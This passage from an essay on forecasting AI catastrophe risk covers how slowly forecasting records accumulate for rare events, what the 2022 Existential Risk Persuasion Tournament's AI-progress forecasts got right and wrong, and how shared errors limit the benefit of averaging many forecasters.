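Reaching 95% confidence would take about three centuries. Many published figures cover the whole period to 2100, so by then they would provide only as much evidence as the first row shows. A single catastrophe would favor the 10% forecaster by ten to one, provided that people survived to compare the forecasts.

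Epidemiologists can learn faster because they can test the same kind of forecast in many places. If the two forecasts were for a severe outbreak in each of 50 states, and no state had one, the odds would be 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1, after a single season. The real odds would be lower because outbreaks in neighboring states are not independent.

A forecaster would struggle to prove her skill by forecasting rare events on other subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher.

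Those enormous numbers depend partly on the setup. If both answered the same questions, and all the events had true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. So a tournament of rare events is possible. It would show who is good at forecasting rare events in general, but a skeptic could still doubt that this skill extends to AI.

Until a rare event happens, forecasters who ignore it look better than those who take it seriously. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere considers a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. The first one takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until then people who say "almost zero" have a slightly better record than people who correctly say 2%.

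### The tournament of 2022

Near-term questions might separate good forecasters from bad ones if the catastrophe itself can't. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped to test this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related fields.

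*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament with 172 questions and four stages of discussion. The organizers designed the stages to reward participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody could check a forecast for 2100, so for such questions the organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

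According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers wanted the experts and superforecasters to converge, but the two groups mostly did not. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly speculation about how an AI might behave, with no quantitative models of the danger.

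By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
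| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four. If the four results were independent, we could divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiply the ratios, which would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster AI progress probably raised all four scores. Counted as one piece of evidence of average strength, the results favor the experts by only about 3 to 1. They also concern only how fast AI improves, so a forecaster could have been right about them and still be wrong about the danger.

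Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, the median expert expected machines to remove 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

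The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Skill at near-term forecasting may be irrelevant to judging catastrophic risk, or 38 questions may be too few to measure that skill well. The success of the no-change formula is another reason to be wary of relying on track records, because that formula would assign AI catastrophe a probability of zero.

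Other evidence on long-range skill is mixed. Sempere cites research by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which experts' political predictions five years ahead were little better than chance. In a later study, experts predicted slow-moving political conditions fairly well 25 years ahead, but AI is unlikely to be slow-moving. Sempere's group of successful forecasters was more likely to expect AI to transform the world than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were, so the forecast depends partly on which good forecasters an organizer invites.

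Forecasters with a good record on AI may not be reliable on every part of an AI forecast. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that Kokotajlo's 2021 story was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture, which increasingly determine what happens with AI.

There is only early evidence of how accurate the Institute's current panel is. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is the same error as in 2022, even though the current panelists joined after ChatGPT's release and had seen several years of rapid progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's more recent forecasts of METR's time horizon, which METR's later measurements will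 test.

If experts keep underestimating the speed of AI progress, a reader could reasonably assign fast progress a higher probability than they do. That would raise the reader's estimate of total risk if the reader thinks fast progress is more dangerous. But the experts' errors about speed would not show whether the panel's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, given rapid progress, is too high or too low.

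### Averaging forecasters who share their errors

Combining forecasts helps most when forecasters make different mistakes, because a forecast that is too high partly offsets one that is too low. If both are too low for the same reason, their average is too low as well.

Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and let ρ be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

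n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the correlation between forecasters (ρ) is 0.5, adding 90 forecasters to the first ten helps less than adding one independent forecaster. A group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent forecasters, which is 2 in this case.

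Epidemiological forecasts aren't fully independent either, since the Hub's teams used the same case data and discussed their results with each other. But each team built its own model. AI forecasters often study the same METR chart and read each other's models. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 largely because of work by Lifland and Jurkovic, so his forecast is not independent of theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published medians from the 2022 tournament could anchor later forecasts, especially if organizers reward people for predicting each other's answers.

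The 2022 tournament shows both the benefit and the limit of averaging. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a large gain. Yet both groups underestimated all four AI results, and a median can't correct an error that most people share. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous math problems) that year. Some researchers think these misses are one large shared error and expect forecasters to do better later.

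Adding forecasters can make an ensemble worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasting bots in which a team of the ten best bots nearly tied a team of professional human forecasters, scoring 0.26 points per question lower. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals. The weaker bots presumably shared some errors, since random errors would mostly have canceled out in a team that large.

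Organizers of an AI hub could reduce the problem by recruiting people who work differently. Sarma and colleagues suggest economists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems. The organizers should also publish the spread of answers, because an average can hide strong disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Institute's paper on its current panel, attributes about half of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts.

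Discussion is still useful because it let the Hub's teams catch misread scenarios. An AI hub could collect everyone's first answers in private, then hold the discussion and collect second answers with a written reason for each change. A change that corrects a misreading of "strong safeguards" is an improvement. If ten people changed their answers because they all found the same speaker convincing, the organizers should count their new answers as little more than one opinion.
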